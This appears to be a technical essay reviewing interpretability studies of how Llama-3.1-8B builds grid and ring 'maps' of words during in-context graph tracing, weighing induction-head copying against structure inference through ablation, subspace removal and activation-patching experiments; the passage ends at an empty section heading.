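If mixing shapes the class means, it should also affect single activations. Arditi plotted each of the last 200 positions of a 1,400-token walk in the plane of the class means. Positions with the same current word form clusters according to the previous word. When "math" follows "plane", the activation tends to lie between the averages for "math" and "plane", and when it follows "egg", between those for "math" and "egg". A class-mean plot hides this because it averages over the previous words.

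Arditi lists several limitations of his toy model. It has one mixing step on fixed vectors, while the real network has many heads and layers that keep transforming the residual stream. A real head also passes the previous word's vector through a matrix before adding it, which keeps only part of the information and may change the vector's direction.

The result depends on the second simplification. An induction head has to distinguish "the word here is bird" from "the word before this was bird", which is easier if the previous-token head writes the trace of "bird" in directions of its own. If it writes the whole trace in separate directions, at the same strength as before, the normalised energy is 24/22, or about 1.09, which is no lower than for random vectors. This is because two neighbours on the ring never have a neighbour in common, so their traces are no more alike than their original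 vectors were. One round of mixing therefore lowers the energy only if a word's trace partly resembles the word's own vector. The plot of single activations suggests that it does, at least in the plane of the map, since a trace in wholly separate directions would not move the activation for "math" towards "plane".

Another gap is that previous-token heads are active from the start of the prompt, yet the grid becomes clear only after many tokens. Each class mean covers a fixed number of recent positions, so once the prompt is longer than that window, the number of visits in each average stays about the same. Averaging over more visits therefore can't explain the delay, and the activations themselves must keep changing as the context grows.

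### Convergence over context and layers

For a fuller account, Arditi cites *Provable Low-Frequency Bias of In-Context Learning of Representations* (2025), in which Yang, Tanaka and Hu prove that the map emerges if attention has a certain form. They call the process double convergence because it occurs across both the prompt and the layers.

Over the course of the prompt, the activations for a given word approach a single vector that depends on the word and not on its position. At position *k*, their distance from that vector is at most a constant divided by √*k*, though the constant may grow slowly with the length of the whole prompt. Halving this limit takes four times as much context, which could explain why the shape sharpens late. The proof gives only an upper limit and doesn't predict the prompt length at which the grid should become visible.

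Across the layers, attention repeatedly mixes these settled vectors. If *z<sub>x</sub>* is the vector for word *x*, one layer of attention turns it into

$$z'_x = \rho_A\, z_x + \rho_B\, \frac{\sum_{y \sim x} \pi_y z_y}{\sum_{y \sim x} \pi_y} + \text{a vector shared by all words}$$

The sums run over the neighbours *y* of *x*, and *π<sub>y</sub>* is the share of the walk spent at *y*. The weight *ρ<sub>A</sub>* is how much attention goes to earlier occurrences of the same word, and *ρ<sub>B</sub>* is how much goes to its neighbours. The last term comes from attention to the first token and to words in general, and PCA removes it. Each layer therefore mixes the activations of neighbouring words. Patterns that vary slowly over the graph, which Yang and colleagues call low-frequency, shrink less than patterns that flip from word to word, so they dominate after enough layers.

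On the 16-word ring, with equal weight on a word and its neighbours, the normalised energy would fall from 1.07 to 0.40 after one round, 0.26 after two and 0.20 after three. It can't go below 0.08, the energy of the slowest wave. Yang and colleagues similarly argue that the energy in Llama-3.1-8B decreases but doesn't vanish because, across layers, the fast patterns lose energy while the slow ones keep or gain it. They regard the falling energy as a by-product of this process. In their view, the minimisation hypothesis doesn't explain why a model would minimise energy, or why it would stop above zero when zero is easy to reach.

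Their theory also accounts for a distortion in the plots, where the grid is wider in the middle and squeezed at the edges. Park and colleagues attributed this to the walk visiting central words more often. Yang and colleagues attribute it to the mixing, which gives more weight to frequently visited neighbours. In the grid shown earlier, the average for "bird" would be 2/9 "apple", 3/9 "car" and 4/9 "milk", which pulls "bird" towards the centre. However, some squeezing needs no special explanation, because in the ordinary spectral embedding of a 4×4 grid, the gap between an outer column and the next is only 71% of the gap between the two middle columns.

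### How far the assumptions hold

Yang and colleagues assume the attention pattern rather than deriving it from the workings of the model. They say they aim to show what follows from the pattern, not why it arises. Each head's attention must be a combination of four kinds: attention to the same word, to its neighbours, to words in general, and to the first token. Each of the first three kinds must be spread over the words in proportion to how often they occur. The main proof also leaves out residual connections, the additions that make up the residual stream. In an appendix, Yang and colleagues restore these connections and find that convergence is slower but still occurs, provided that the slow patterns keep a large enough advantage.

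Yang and colleagues tested the assumption by measuring attention in a real model and found that more than 72% of it falls on the same word, a neighbour or the first token. This test is weaker than it sounds, because on the 4×4 grid, attention spread evenly over the whole prompt would already place about 28% of its weight on the same word or a neighbour (again worked out from the definitions), and attention to the first token adds nothing to the shape.

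Previous-token heads also fit the assumption poorly. They put nearly all of their attention on one neighbour, the word just visited, while the proof needs attention spread over all the neighbours. As a result, in Arditi's plot of single activations, the activation for "math" still depends on which word came before, even after well over 1,000 tokens, so it has not settled on one vector. The theorem allows for this at any finite length, since its constant can be large, but this dependence means the theory describes the class means better than it describes the activations the model uses at each step.

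Yang and colleagues also tested a prediction about noise by letting the walk jump to a random word 1% of the time and counting the invalid steps in the model's output. With a long enough context, the model stopped producing invalid steps, although its input still contained them. Copying the most frequent successor would give the same result. After 88 visits to "bird", each true neighbour has followed it about 29 times and stray words about once in total, so this rule never picks a stray word.

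These findings do not make double convergence an argument for the structure account. Yang and colleagues present their attention patterns as a generalisation of induction heads, and averaging over neighbours produces the map whether or not a later layer uses it. A similar geometry also appears when networks store a graph in their weights during training. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) finds that the resulting embeddings resemble those of Node2Vec, a much simpler method for representing a graph's nodes as vectors, and attributes both to a bias of training towards the same smooth patterns. Because such different processes produce similar geometry, the geometry alone is weak evidence for which process produced it.

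### The same words in new places

If the model had a general-purpose map, with fixed directions for "left" and "up", the plane of the map should stay the same when the words change places. jackransome took the plane spanned by the top two components in each of ten runs and measured the chordal distance between these planes. This distance is 0 for identical planes and about 1.41 for two random planes in a 4,096-dimensional space.

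The planes were very similar when the same words were in the same places, but barely aligned when new words were in new places. They were also barely aligned when the same words were in new places. He had expected those planes to be similar, on the theory that the map is a modification of the words' own vectors.

Neighbour mixing explains the result, as jackransome points out. The left-to-right direction of the map is roughly the vectors of the words on the right minus those of the words on the left, so moving the words changes the difference. For 16 random word vectors placed at random twice, a rough calculation from the mixing model gives an expected chordal distance of about 1.32, not far from the 1.41 for unrelated planes.

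This is evidence against a reusable set of coordinates, but the structure account could still be right, because a model could infer the grid afresh for each prompt and store it in whatever directions the words provide. The result also suggests that a plane found with one placement will be of little use for changing the model's behaviour with another.

### Two graphs in one prompt

Kowalyshyn and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion from prompts that alternate between grid and ring walks over the same 16 words. They report that with equal amounts of each (ρ = 0.5) and 1,400 tokens of context, the model encodes both graphs at once in orthogonal subspaces (sets of directions, such as the plane spanned by two components). They argue that copying local transitions would instead produce a single blended representation.

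PCA makes every component orthogonal to the earlier ones, so any two shapes that appear in different components of the same analysis lie in orthogonal subspaces, whatever produced them. The orthogonality is therefore not a finding about the model, and the same was true of the two rings of weekdays. The published plots draw the grid's edges and then the ring's edges over the same projections, so they don't separate the two graphs either. Kowalyshyn and colleagues leave measuring the angles between the subspaces and each graph's smooth patterns to future work.

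What remains is the claim that both shapes are recoverable, and that a blend could not contain them. A blend of neighbours can in fact keep two structures apart. Take two rings over the same 16 words, the second linking words that are three places apart on the first, and let the prompt spend equal time on each. Every word then has four neighbours, two per ring, and a previous-token head mixes in all four equally. (This example is an argument from the mixing model, not a simulation of the experiment.) The waves of the first ring are also waves of the second, only at different speeds, so the effect of mixing on each can be worked out as before:

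| Pattern | Share of variance after mixing | Components |
|---|---|---|
| Once round the first ring | 34% | 1 and 2 |
| Once round the second ring | 20% | 3 and 4 |
| Each other pair of waves | 12.5% or less | 5 and later |

A plot of components 1 and 2 would show the first ring, and a plot of components 3 and 4 the second. Normalised energy falls from 1.07 to 0.75 for both rings at once. The head that does this averages over all transitions, regardless of which ring they came from, and PCA separates the patterns afterwards.

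The example is favourable because the slowest waves of the two rings are exactly orthogonal. The slowest waves of a grid and a ring with arbitrary placements would usually overlap somewhat, so the components might show combinations of the two graphs. Nobody appears to have published a simulation of neighbour mixing on the actual grid and ring. It would be easy to run, and comparing its components with the model's at each value of ρ would show whether the activations contain anything beyond the blend.

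Kowalyshyn and colleagues say that the geometry and the jump in accuracy "move together", but the energies they report for the ring don't support the claim that the model's activations take on more of the graph's structure as the context grows. By their definition, lower normalised energy means more structure, yet it rises from 0.785 at short context to 0.828 ± 0.076 at 1,400 tokens, a change smaller than the stated uncertainty. Both values are below the 1.07 for random vectors, which suggests that neighbours are somewhat alike at both lengths. The PCA plots do show the ring more clearly at 1,400 tokens. The two results can both be correct, because a plot shows only the two strongest components while the energy counts every direction.

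## What happens when heads or directions are removed

Neighbour mixing produces a map whether or not the model uses it. A more direct way to test whether the model uses the map is to remove something from the model and measure how well it still predicts. In the graph tracing task, researchers have removed attention heads in the induction circuit and have also removed the directions in which the map lies.

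### Scoring the heads

In *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits*, Arditi finds the heads by their attention. He draws 32 random tokens, repeats them once to make a sequence of 64, and records where each of Llama-3.1-8B's 1,024 heads attends. Each head gets two scores:

- The induction score is the average attention weight, over the second half of the sequence, on the position 31 places back. The current token first appeared 32 places back, so this is the position of the token that followed it.
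- The previous-token score is the average weight on the position one place back.

He averages both over 32 such sequences and ranks all the heads by each. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) reports a similar test on the closely related Llama-3-8B, in which only about 3% of heads, or roughly 31, scored 0.3 or more, with some as high as 0.98. If Llama-3.1-8B is similar, a list of the top 32 heads would include nearly every head with a clear induction pattern.

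The score measures only where a head attends. *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (2024) uses a separate copying score to check that the head also raises the logit of the token it attends to. Testing on random tokens may also miss some relevant heads. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) finds that the heads that copy random tokens are largely different from those that copy whole concepts. Literal copying of single words should depend on the random-token heads, but the ranking could miss heads capable of fuzzy copying, which would then stay in the model.

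### What the model loses

Arditi then sets the outputs of the top-ranked heads to zero, a procedure called zero ablation, and runs the model on 16 walks, one starting from each word. As a control, he removes four sets of 32 random heads, excluding the top 32 heads on each list. The accuracies are approximate.

| Heads removed | Accuracy | Grid in the PCA plot |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | Clear |
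| 32 random heads | 0.85 | Not reported |
| Top 4 induction heads | 0.60 | Not reported |
| Top 32 induction heads | 0.40 | Still there |
| Top 2 previous-token heads | Below 0.60 | Not reported |
| Top 32 previous-token heads | 0.30 | Disrupted |

The accuracy curves differ too. Without the induction heads, accuracy still rises as the walk gets longer. Without the previous-token heads, it levels off.

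A weakened copier would also keep improving. The hesitant copier has accuracy *v*/(*v* + *C*) after *v* visits to a word, and *C* = 7 gives the normal 0.90 at 1,000 tokens. These calculations are again illustrative and are not Arditi's. For accuracy at 1,000 tokens to be 0.60, *C* must be about 42, and for 0.40 it must be about 94. With *C* at 94, accuracy would still rise from 0.40 at 1,000 tokens to 0.48 at 1,400.

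Without the traces left by previous-token heads, nothing marks the positions that came after "bird", so a copier can learn only how often each word occurs. Predicting from those frequencies scores about 0.21, no matter how long the walk is. Arditi observes a slightly higher score of 0.30, so some of the remaining heads presumably still carry information about word order.

### How far the losses favour copying

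The ablations support the claim that most of the model's accuracy depends on the ablated heads, but not the stronger claim in the conference abstract of Arditi's post that induction circuits can "fully" explain its performance. An accuracy of 0.40 is still twice what the model would get by spreading its probability evenly over the 16 words. Lower-ranked induction heads, fuzzy copying or inference about the graph could account for the rest. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), removing all the induction heads reduced models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance on a synthetic sequence task, but a model with 3 billion stayed above chance.

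Removing random heads is a weak control, because most heads contribute little to any one task. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) removed five random heads from Llama-3.1-8B and found average changes of 6% or less on eight benchmarks. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) used a stricter control. In small language models, it removed the top induction head and, separately, the MLP of the same layer, which processes each position on its own. Removing the MLP hurt copying about as much as removing the head, or more. A large drop in performance after removing a component therefore shows that the component matters, but not that it performs the task alone.

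A model needs previous-token heads to infer the graph as well as to copy, because the prompt shows each edge only by putting two words side by side. If the model can't tell which word came before which, it can't count transitions or work out a graph from them. We would therefore expect the loss of both accuracy and the map whether the map is a by-product of copying or the model builds it and predicts from it.

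Removing the top 32 induction heads is more informative. The grid is still visible but accuracy is only 0.40, so a map in the activations is not enough for good predictions. This is evidence against a version of the structure account in which later layers read the neighbours off the map without induction heads. But the induction heads could still be what reads the map.

*Are In-Context Images Worth 10 Dimensions?* (2026) reports such an arrangement in a task where a model labels a new image using labelled examples in its prompt. The paper defines induction heads as the heads that attend most strongly to the example labels. They become much more common just after the layer where a low-dimensional geometry has fully formed, and 23.29% of them have an accuracy above 80%. Removing the geometry cuts that share to 1.37%. A model can therefore need induction heads and also use a geometry. Showing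 that the model doesn't use the grid in the graph task would require destroying the grid while keeping accuracy near 0.90, and neither of Arditi's ablations does this.

A variant of ablation used by Olsson and colleagues could clarify what the previous-token heads are needed for. They run the model intact and save every head's attention pattern, then run it again with one head's output set to zero and all the heads forced to use the saved patterns. On the copying account, previous-token heads matter because their traces determine where induction heads attend. With attention fixed, an induction head at "bird" would still attend to "milk" and "car", so most of the accuracy should remain. A large loss would mean that later layers use the traces in some other way, perhaps as a map. Arditi reports only ordinary ablation, in which later attention patterns change too.

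### Zero, mean and resample ablation

Zero is not a neutral value for a head's output. We can write the output of head *h* on prompt *x* as

$$a_h(x) = \mu_h + \delta_h(x)$$

where *μ<sub>h</sub>* is its average over some set of prompts and *δ<sub>h</sub>*(*x*) is what is particular to this prompt. As *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) explains, zero ablation removes both terms, while mean ablation puts the average in place of the output and so removes only the second. Later layers learned to work with the average present. When it disappears, they receive combinations of activations that never occurred in training, and they may fail for that reason alone.

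Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call the loss of information about the prompt "deletion" and the confusion caused by the replacement value "spoofing". To reduce spoofing, they search for the constant replacement that does the least harm. They tested this on GPT-2 small with sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which should end with "John". For the median component, the best constant caused 11.1% of the harm done by zero ablation and 33.0% of the harm done by mean ablation. This means most of the effect of zeroing a typical component in that test was spoofing.

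Large effects may depend less on the ablation method. When *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* removed the five most important heads for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from Llama-3.1-8B, performance fell by 40.6% with zero ablation and 36.3% with mean ablation. Arditi's drops are also large and may well persist with another method, but he used only zero ablation. He also doesn't report how the ablated model performs on ordinary text, which would help show whether ablation removed a specific ability or damaged the model generally.

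Mean ablation requires a choice of prompts to average over. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, point out that this method deletes only what varies across those prompts and preserves what they share. To take an example argued from the mixing model, suppose we replaced a previous-token head's output at every "milk" with its average over all "milk" positions in walks on the same grid. The average would be a blend of "bird", "house", "sand" and "plane", the four neighbours of "milk". An induction head at "bird" would partly match that blend and correctly copy "milk", and the map would survive too. The ablation would do little damage on either account because it would leave the edges in place. Averaging over walks with many different arrangements of the words would remove the edges.

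Resample ablation replaces the head's output with its output on another randomly chosen prompt. The head really produces such outputs, but in this task they would be misleading. For example, a "milk" that followed "bird" might receive a trace of "math", and an induction head at "math" would then wrongly copy "milk". Part of the resulting drop in performance would come from these false traces.

### Removing the plane of the map

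jackransome removed the map and left the heads alone. To remove a subspace from an activation *h*, one subtracts the part of *h* that lies in it:

$$h' = h - \sum_{i=1}^{k} (h \cdot u_i)\, u_i$$

where *u*<sub>1</sub>, …, *u<sub>k</sub>* are perpendicular directions of length one that span the subspace. The plane of the map varies a little between walks, even when the words stay in the same places. He therefore took the top two principal components from each of ten runs, ran PCA on these 20 directions, and kept the first three components, which explain 93.3% of the variation. He then tested the model on prompts with the same words in the same places.

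| Removed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 89.4% |
| A random three-dimensional subspace | 89.7% |
| The map's three-dimensional subspace | 69.5% |
| The top 32 "copy heads" | 28% |
| The top 32 "copy heads" and the map's subspace | 20% |

The last figure is close to his chance level of 18.8%. He concludes that the geometry is a significant part of how the heads contribute to performance, not a side effect.

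In Arditi's experiments, the grid survived the removal of the induction heads but broke down when he removed the previous-token heads, which he says cause the neighbour mixing. jackransome's summary incorrectly says that removing induction heads destroyed both performance and geometry, and that induction heads cause the mixing. The "copy heads" appear to be the previous-token heads, since removing two copy heads gives 55% and removing 32 gives 28%, close to Arditi's results for previous-token heads.

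Removing the three directions cut accuracy from 89.4% to 69.5%, so the model uses something they contain. But if the map comes from neighbour mixing, its directions are built from the words' own vectors, and removing them makes the words harder to tell apart. An induction head has to distinguish the words both to find earlier visits to "bird" and to copy the word that came next, so a model that only copied would also lose accuracy. jackransome doesn't give the layer at which he removed the subspace, so it is unclear whether the removal affected the induction heads' matching or only the final logits.

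Removing a random subspace is a weak control. Three random directions in a 4,096-dimensional space contain on average 3/4,096, or about 0.07%, of a vector's squared length, so removing them changes almost nothing. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) acknowledges this weakness in its own random control, which matches the number of dimensions but not how much of the activation they carry. *Probing Spectrum-Like Organization of States of Mind in Transformer Representation Spaces* (2025) found that, across five sets of activations, its learned direction captured 1.63% to 4.82% of the variance, while random directions averaged 0.049% to 0.259%.

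Random directions drawn from within the top principal components, which *SteerCheck* (2026) uses as one of its controls, would be a fairer comparison. One could also remove the map's subspace while the model repeats an arbitrary list of the same 16 words. This task has no graph to represent, but induction heads still have to distinguish the words. A similar loss of accuracy would suggest that the removal disrupts word identity. If the removal impaired graph tracing but not list copying, the loss of the map would be the more likely explanation.

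Removing both the heads and the directions already suggests that the directions may carry word identity. Removing the top 32 previous-token heads disrupts the grid, so little of the map should remain. Removing the three directions as well still lowers accuracy from 28% to 20%, which eliminates about 8 of the remaining 9 points above chance. In the intact model, removing the directions eliminates about 20 of 71 points. The directions therefore probably carry something useful besides the map, but the evidence is weak because the combined figures are rounded and part of the map may survive the loss of the heads.

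### Moving a word across the map

Removing a head or direction can show only that something useful has been lost. *Emergent Structured Representations Support In-Context Inference in Large Language Models* finds that removing a subspace hurts performance in a different in-context task, and also that restoring the subspace in a corrupted run brings performance back.

Park and colleagues tried something similar on the graph by changing a word's position on the map. They took the activation at the last word of the prompt, say "bird", and changed its first two principal components to match those of the average activation for another word, say "phone", over the last 200 positions, leaving the rest unchanged. If the model then treats the walk as being at "phone", it should predict one of phone's neighbours.

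They repeated this for 1,000 contexts and every possible target. The table gives Hit@1, the share of cases in which the model's top prediction is a neighbour of the target.

| Edit | Ring | Grid | Hexagonal lattice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.07 |
| Random vector | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.06 |
| First two components | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.30 |
| First three components | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.42 |

The score without an edit is above zero because two words can share a neighbour. On the 4×4 grid, a model that always makes a valid step from the original word would land on a neighbour of a random target about 14% of the time (calculated from the definitions). The edit raises the score far above the baseline, though the random vector is again a weak control. Park and colleagues call the method "rudimentary" and claim only that the components have some causal role.

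The structure account directly predicts this result, since it holds that the components represent the walk's current position. Changing them should therefore change which neighbours the model predicts.

Copying predicts a shift in the same direction. Because the components also distinguish the words, the edited "bird" vector partly resembles "phone". An induction head at that position would match earlier occurrences of "phone" more strongly and copy the words that followed them. If the edit is in a late layer, copying could produce the shift even if no induction head acts after the edit. By then, induction heads have already written output at the "phone" positions that raises the logits of phone's neighbours, and the edit may carry part of that output over to "bird".

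The improvement from two components to three doesn't help decide between the accounts. Sixteen averages differ along at most 15 directions, so editing all 15 would make the activation match the average for "phone" in every respect that separates the words. Both accounts would then predict phone's neighbours.

Changing only part of a vector can also affect the output in ways that don't occur in normal operation. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) shows that such an edit can activate an otherwise dormant pathway. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) recounts an example from a task of completing sentences with the right name, in which editing a single direction in an MLP reduced the logit difference between the right and wrong names by 46.7%, while replacing the MLP's whole activation increased it by only 8%. Park and colleagues' edit likewise combines two or three components of "phone"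 with the rest of "bird", which no real walk would produce. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) finds that many methods cause such departures from natural activations, but that some are harmless. Activation patching can avoid mixing parts of two words in one vector by replacing the whole state.

The editing test would be more informative if the walk left out one edge of the grid. Suppose a short walk covers most of the grid but never crosses between "phone" and "sun", and we then move "bird" to phone's position. Literal copying could favour "rock" and "math", which have followed "phone", but would not make "sun" more likely. A model that had inferred the grid and was using these components as coordinates could favour "sun" as well.

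## What activation patching shows

Park and colleagues edited only a few components of an activation. Kowalyshyn and colleagues instead used activation patching to transfer whole activations between grid and ring prompts. They conclude that Llama-3.1-8B both copies transitions and infers the graph.

### Swapping activations between two runs

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, illustrate the method with the prompts "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". They run the model on the first prompt, called clean, and save its activations. They then run it on the second, called corrupt, once normally and once with a single activation replaced by the saved one. If the model answers "Paris" instead of "Rome" after the replacement, that activation matters for the answer. "Corrupt" only means that this prompt receives the saved activation.

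On the graph task, the procedure of Kowalyshyn and colleagues works like this:

1. Generate a clean prompt from a walk on one graph and a corrupt prompt from a walk on the other, both ending in the same word, say "bird". To control the last word, start each walk there and reverse it.
2. Run the model on the clean prompt and save the residual stream at the final position after layer *ℓ*.
3. Run it on the corrupt prompt and record the logits.
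4. Run it on the corrupt prompt again, but replace the residual stream at the final position after layer *ℓ* with the saved one. The later layers then work as usual and can still attend to the rest of the corrupt prompt.
5. Score how far the logits have moved towards those of the clean run, and repeat for other layers and other pairs.

The score starts from the graph-family contrast. If *N<sub>clean</sub>* and *N<sub>corrupt</sub>* are the sets of neighbours that the final word has on the two graphs, and *z<sub>w</sub>* is the logit of word *w*, the contrast is

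$$\Delta = \frac{1}{|N_{\text{clean}}|}\sum_{w \in N_{\text{clean}}} z_w \;-\; \frac{1}{|N_{\text{corrupt}}|}\sum_{w \in N_{\text{corrupt}}} z_w$$

It is positive when the model favours the final word's neighbours on the clean graph. The normalised effect expresses the change as a share of the distance between the two unpatched runs:

$$E = \frac{\Delta_{\text{patched}} - \Delta_{\text{corrupt}}}{\Delta_{\text{clean}} - \Delta_{\text{corrupt}}}$$

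Suppose the clean prompt is a grid walk, where "bird" is next to "apple", "car" and "milk", and the corrupt prompt is a ring walk, where it is next to "rock" and "math". With invented logits, the calculation could look like this:

| Run | apple | car | milk | rock | math | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean (grid) | 15 | 14 | 16 | 10 | 12 | 15 − 11 = 4 |
| Corrupt (ring) | 10 | 9 | 11 | 17 | 15 | 10 − 16 = −6 |
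| Patched | 14 | 13 | 15 | 13 | 11 | 14 − 12 = 2 |

The effect is (2 + 6)/(4 + 6) = 0.8. A patch that leaves the contrast unchanged scores 0, and one that restores the clean run's contrast scores 1. The score is above 1 if the patch overshoots the clean run's contrast and below 0 if it moves the contrast in the wrong direction.

### The reported effects

Kowalyshyn and colleagues ran this on Llama-3.1-8B with 200 pairs of 1,400-token prompts, patching after eight selected layers from 14 to 30. They give these averages, with standard errors for the effect:

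| Patched after layer | Normalised effect | Held-out contrast |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.598 ± 0.013 | −2.814 |
| 26 | 0.860 ± 0.008 | 0.492 |
| 30 | 0.987 ± 0.001 | 2.000 |

The researchers take the rise to nearly 1 as evidence that late residual-stream states control the model's preference between the graphs, rather than just containing information about the graphs.

The last column checks for copying by dividing the final word's neighbours on the clean graph into "seen" ones, whose edge to the final word occurred in the corrupt prompt in either direction, and "held-out" ones, whose edge did not. The held-out contrast measures support for the held-out neighbours in raw logits. It is positive by layer 26, so the patch favours valid next words that never followed "bird" in the corrupt prompt.

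Kowalyshyn and colleagues see this as evidence that local copying is not the only mechanism. They also say that the held-out effect is delayed, and they think this suggests that locally observed transitions still matter. They base their dual-mechanism view on these findings and the steering results.

### Why a late patch transfers almost everything

The architecture fixes both ends of this curve. (This follows from how transformers work and is not a published result.) The model computes the next-word logits only from the residual stream at the final position after the last layer, so patching there gives exactly the clean logits and an effect of 1 in any transformer on any task. Before the first layer, the final position holds only the vector for "bird", which is the same in both prompts, so patching there has an effect of 0. (Llama models handle word order inside the attention heads, not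 in that vector.) The effect therefore has to rise from 0 to 1 across the layers. At most two of the 32 layers remain after layer 30, so an effect of 0.987 there is close to the 1 guaranteed after the last layer.

Near-complete transfer doesn't distinguish copying from inferring structure. In a model that only copies, by the late layers of the grid run, induction heads have looked up what followed earlier visits to "bird" and written support for "apple", "car" and "milk" into the final position. Patching that state into the ring run moves the support with it, so the patched model favours the grid neighbours. A model that had inferred the whole grid would give the same result.

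Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain that patching in a late-layer component from the clean run can restore a behaviour without restoring the earlier components that produced it, because the patched activation was computed from their clean outputs. In their toy circuit for completing "Nobel Peace" with "Prize", a previous-token head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer turns the combination into "Prize". When they replace both words with random ones, patching the neuron alone restores "Prize", while patching the head alone does not. Patching only the neuron would therefore show where the answer appears but miss the head it depends on. *Weight Patching* (2026), which looks for the source of a behaviour in a model's weights, likewise describes activation patching as identifying where information "becomes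 causally effective during inference".

The middle of the curve could be more revealing, but it shows each layer's share of the contrast only if the layers' contributions add up, which they need not. On that assumption, about 60% of the contrast is in place at the final position by layer 16, another 26% arrives between layers 17 and 26, and 13% between layers 27 and 30. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026), prove that the measured effect of patching a component also includes interactions with the state of other components, and that these grow with the distance between the clean and patched activations. Such interactions are likely here because, after a patch at layer 16, any induction head in a later layer still attends back from "bird" over the ring walk and copies ring neighbours. This pulls the contrast back towards the ring, so 0.598 may understate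 how much of the grid prediction the patched state contained.

### Edges missing from only one prompt

The held-out check was meant to rule out copying, but it is based on the wrong prompt. Kowalyshyn and colleagues use the corrupt prompt to determine which edges are held out, while the patched activation comes from the clean prompt. If the clean prompt is a full-length grid walk, it crosses each edge about 29 times in each direction. Even if "bird" and "milk" are never adjacent in the corrupt ring walk, "milk" would follow "bird" often enough in the grid walk for an induction circuit to copy the pair. The circuit can then write support for "milk" into the state that the experimenter transfers.

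The check does rule out that the patched run's support for "milk" comes from copying "bird milk" from the corrupt prompt. But the copying account doesn't depend on this, because the copying can happen in the clean run, before the patch.

The held-out group may also be nearly the same as the full set of clean neighbours. Sixteen words form 120 possible pairs, and a ring uses 16 of them. If the two graphs place the words independently, a given grid edge has about a 13% chance of also being a ring edge, so about 87% of grid neighbours are held out after a ring walk. We would expect the held-out contrast to rise with the normalised effect, and the published figures fit this. A straight line through the values for layers 16 and 30 predicts a held-out contrast of 0.43 when the effect is 0.860, close to the reported 0.492. Three points are too few to establish much, but we see no sign in them that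 the contrast rises less for held-out edges than for the others.

The delay that Kowalyshyn and colleagues describe could reflect the different scales. The normalised effect starts at 0 by definition. A contrast in raw logits usually starts well below 0, because the corrupt run favours the other graph, and it turns positive only after the patch has overcome that preference. In the invented example, the contrast starts at −6 and doesn't reach 0 until the normalised effect is 0.6. A later crossing therefore doesn't show that a second, slower mechanism supplies the held-out edges.

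### What the pair of prompts changes

Patching can detect only differences between the two prompts. As Heimersheim and Nanda explain, patching from "The Louvre is in" to "The Colosseum is in" finds components that handle the landmark, while patching from an Italian version of the sentence finds components that handle the language.

A grid walk and a ring walk differ in much more than the type of graph. The final word has different neighbours and usually follows a different word, and almost every earlier transition has changed. The transferred preference could therefore be about this particular set of neighbours rather than grids and rings in general. A more controlled pair would use a grid for both prompts. The clean prompt could be a grid walk ending in "bird", and the corrupt prompt the same walk with "bird" and "rock" swapped everywhere except at the last position. "Bird" would then appear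 next to "apple", "car" and "milk" in the clean prompt, and next to "code", "plane" and "phone" in the corrupt one. The prompts would otherwise be identical, and only the last step of the corrupt walk could break the rules of its grid. This pair and the tests below that use it are suggestions, not published experiments.

Both graphs are grids of the same size, so information only that the graph is a grid could not change the contrast. If the effect in the middle layers were as large for this pair as for grid and ring, the patch would mostly be carrying information about the neighbours of "bird", and there would be little reason to describe it as a signal about the family of graph. The effect in late layers would again be near 1 under either explanation.

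The results also depend on how the prompt is corrupted. Some researchers add random noise to the vectors of its key words. Zhang and Nanda compared this with swapping in similar words. When they patched groups of layers in GPT-2 XL to find where it recalls facts, the peak effect was two to five times as high with noise. In GPT-2 small, on sentences like the earlier one about Mary and John, certain heads normally put 0.58 of their attention on the correct name, but with noise they split it between the two names, 0.26 and 0.21. The noise had disturbed the mechanism as well as removing the information. Grid and ring walks avoid this problem because the model can process both kinds of prompt normally.

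Even when the replacement is similar to the original word, the result depends on which word is replaced. When Zhang and Nanda changed the repeated name in these sentences, patching missed most of the three heads that write the answer, but almost every method they tried found all three when they changed the two names earlier in the sentence. A negative result for a head may therefore mean that its input was the same in both prompts.

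### A score that damage can raise

A logit difference can rise because the clean answers' logits increase or because the corrupt answers' logits decrease. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that any patch that damages the model indiscriminately can raise the difference, because the corrupt model starts with a higher logit for the wrong answer. Suppose a patch in the invented example removed all information about both graphs and gave the five words the same logit. The contrast would rise from −6 to 0 and the normalised effect would be 0.6, although the patch would have added no information about the grid.

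The reported effect of 0.598 at layer 16 could thus combine added support for the clean graph with lost support for the corrupt one. Plotting the two averages separately would show how much each contributes. Another useful check would be to patch in the final state of a walk that also ends in "bird" but comes from a third, unrelated graph. This control should weaken the ring prediction without supplying the grid neighbours, and only the part of the original effect that exceeds the control's would count as transfer. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends patching unrelated states for this purpose. Kowalyshyn and colleagues report controls for steering but none for patching.

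Using logits does avoid a problem with probabilities. Zhang and Nanda found that one head in GPT-2 small suppresses the correct name, but patching missed it when they scored by probability. In the corrupt run, the name's average probability was 0.03, so it could hardly fall further. Grid neighbours that the model has never seen after "bird" in a ring walk would also have probabilities close to zero, and a head that suppressed them further would be just as hard to detect.

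### Patching before the induction heads

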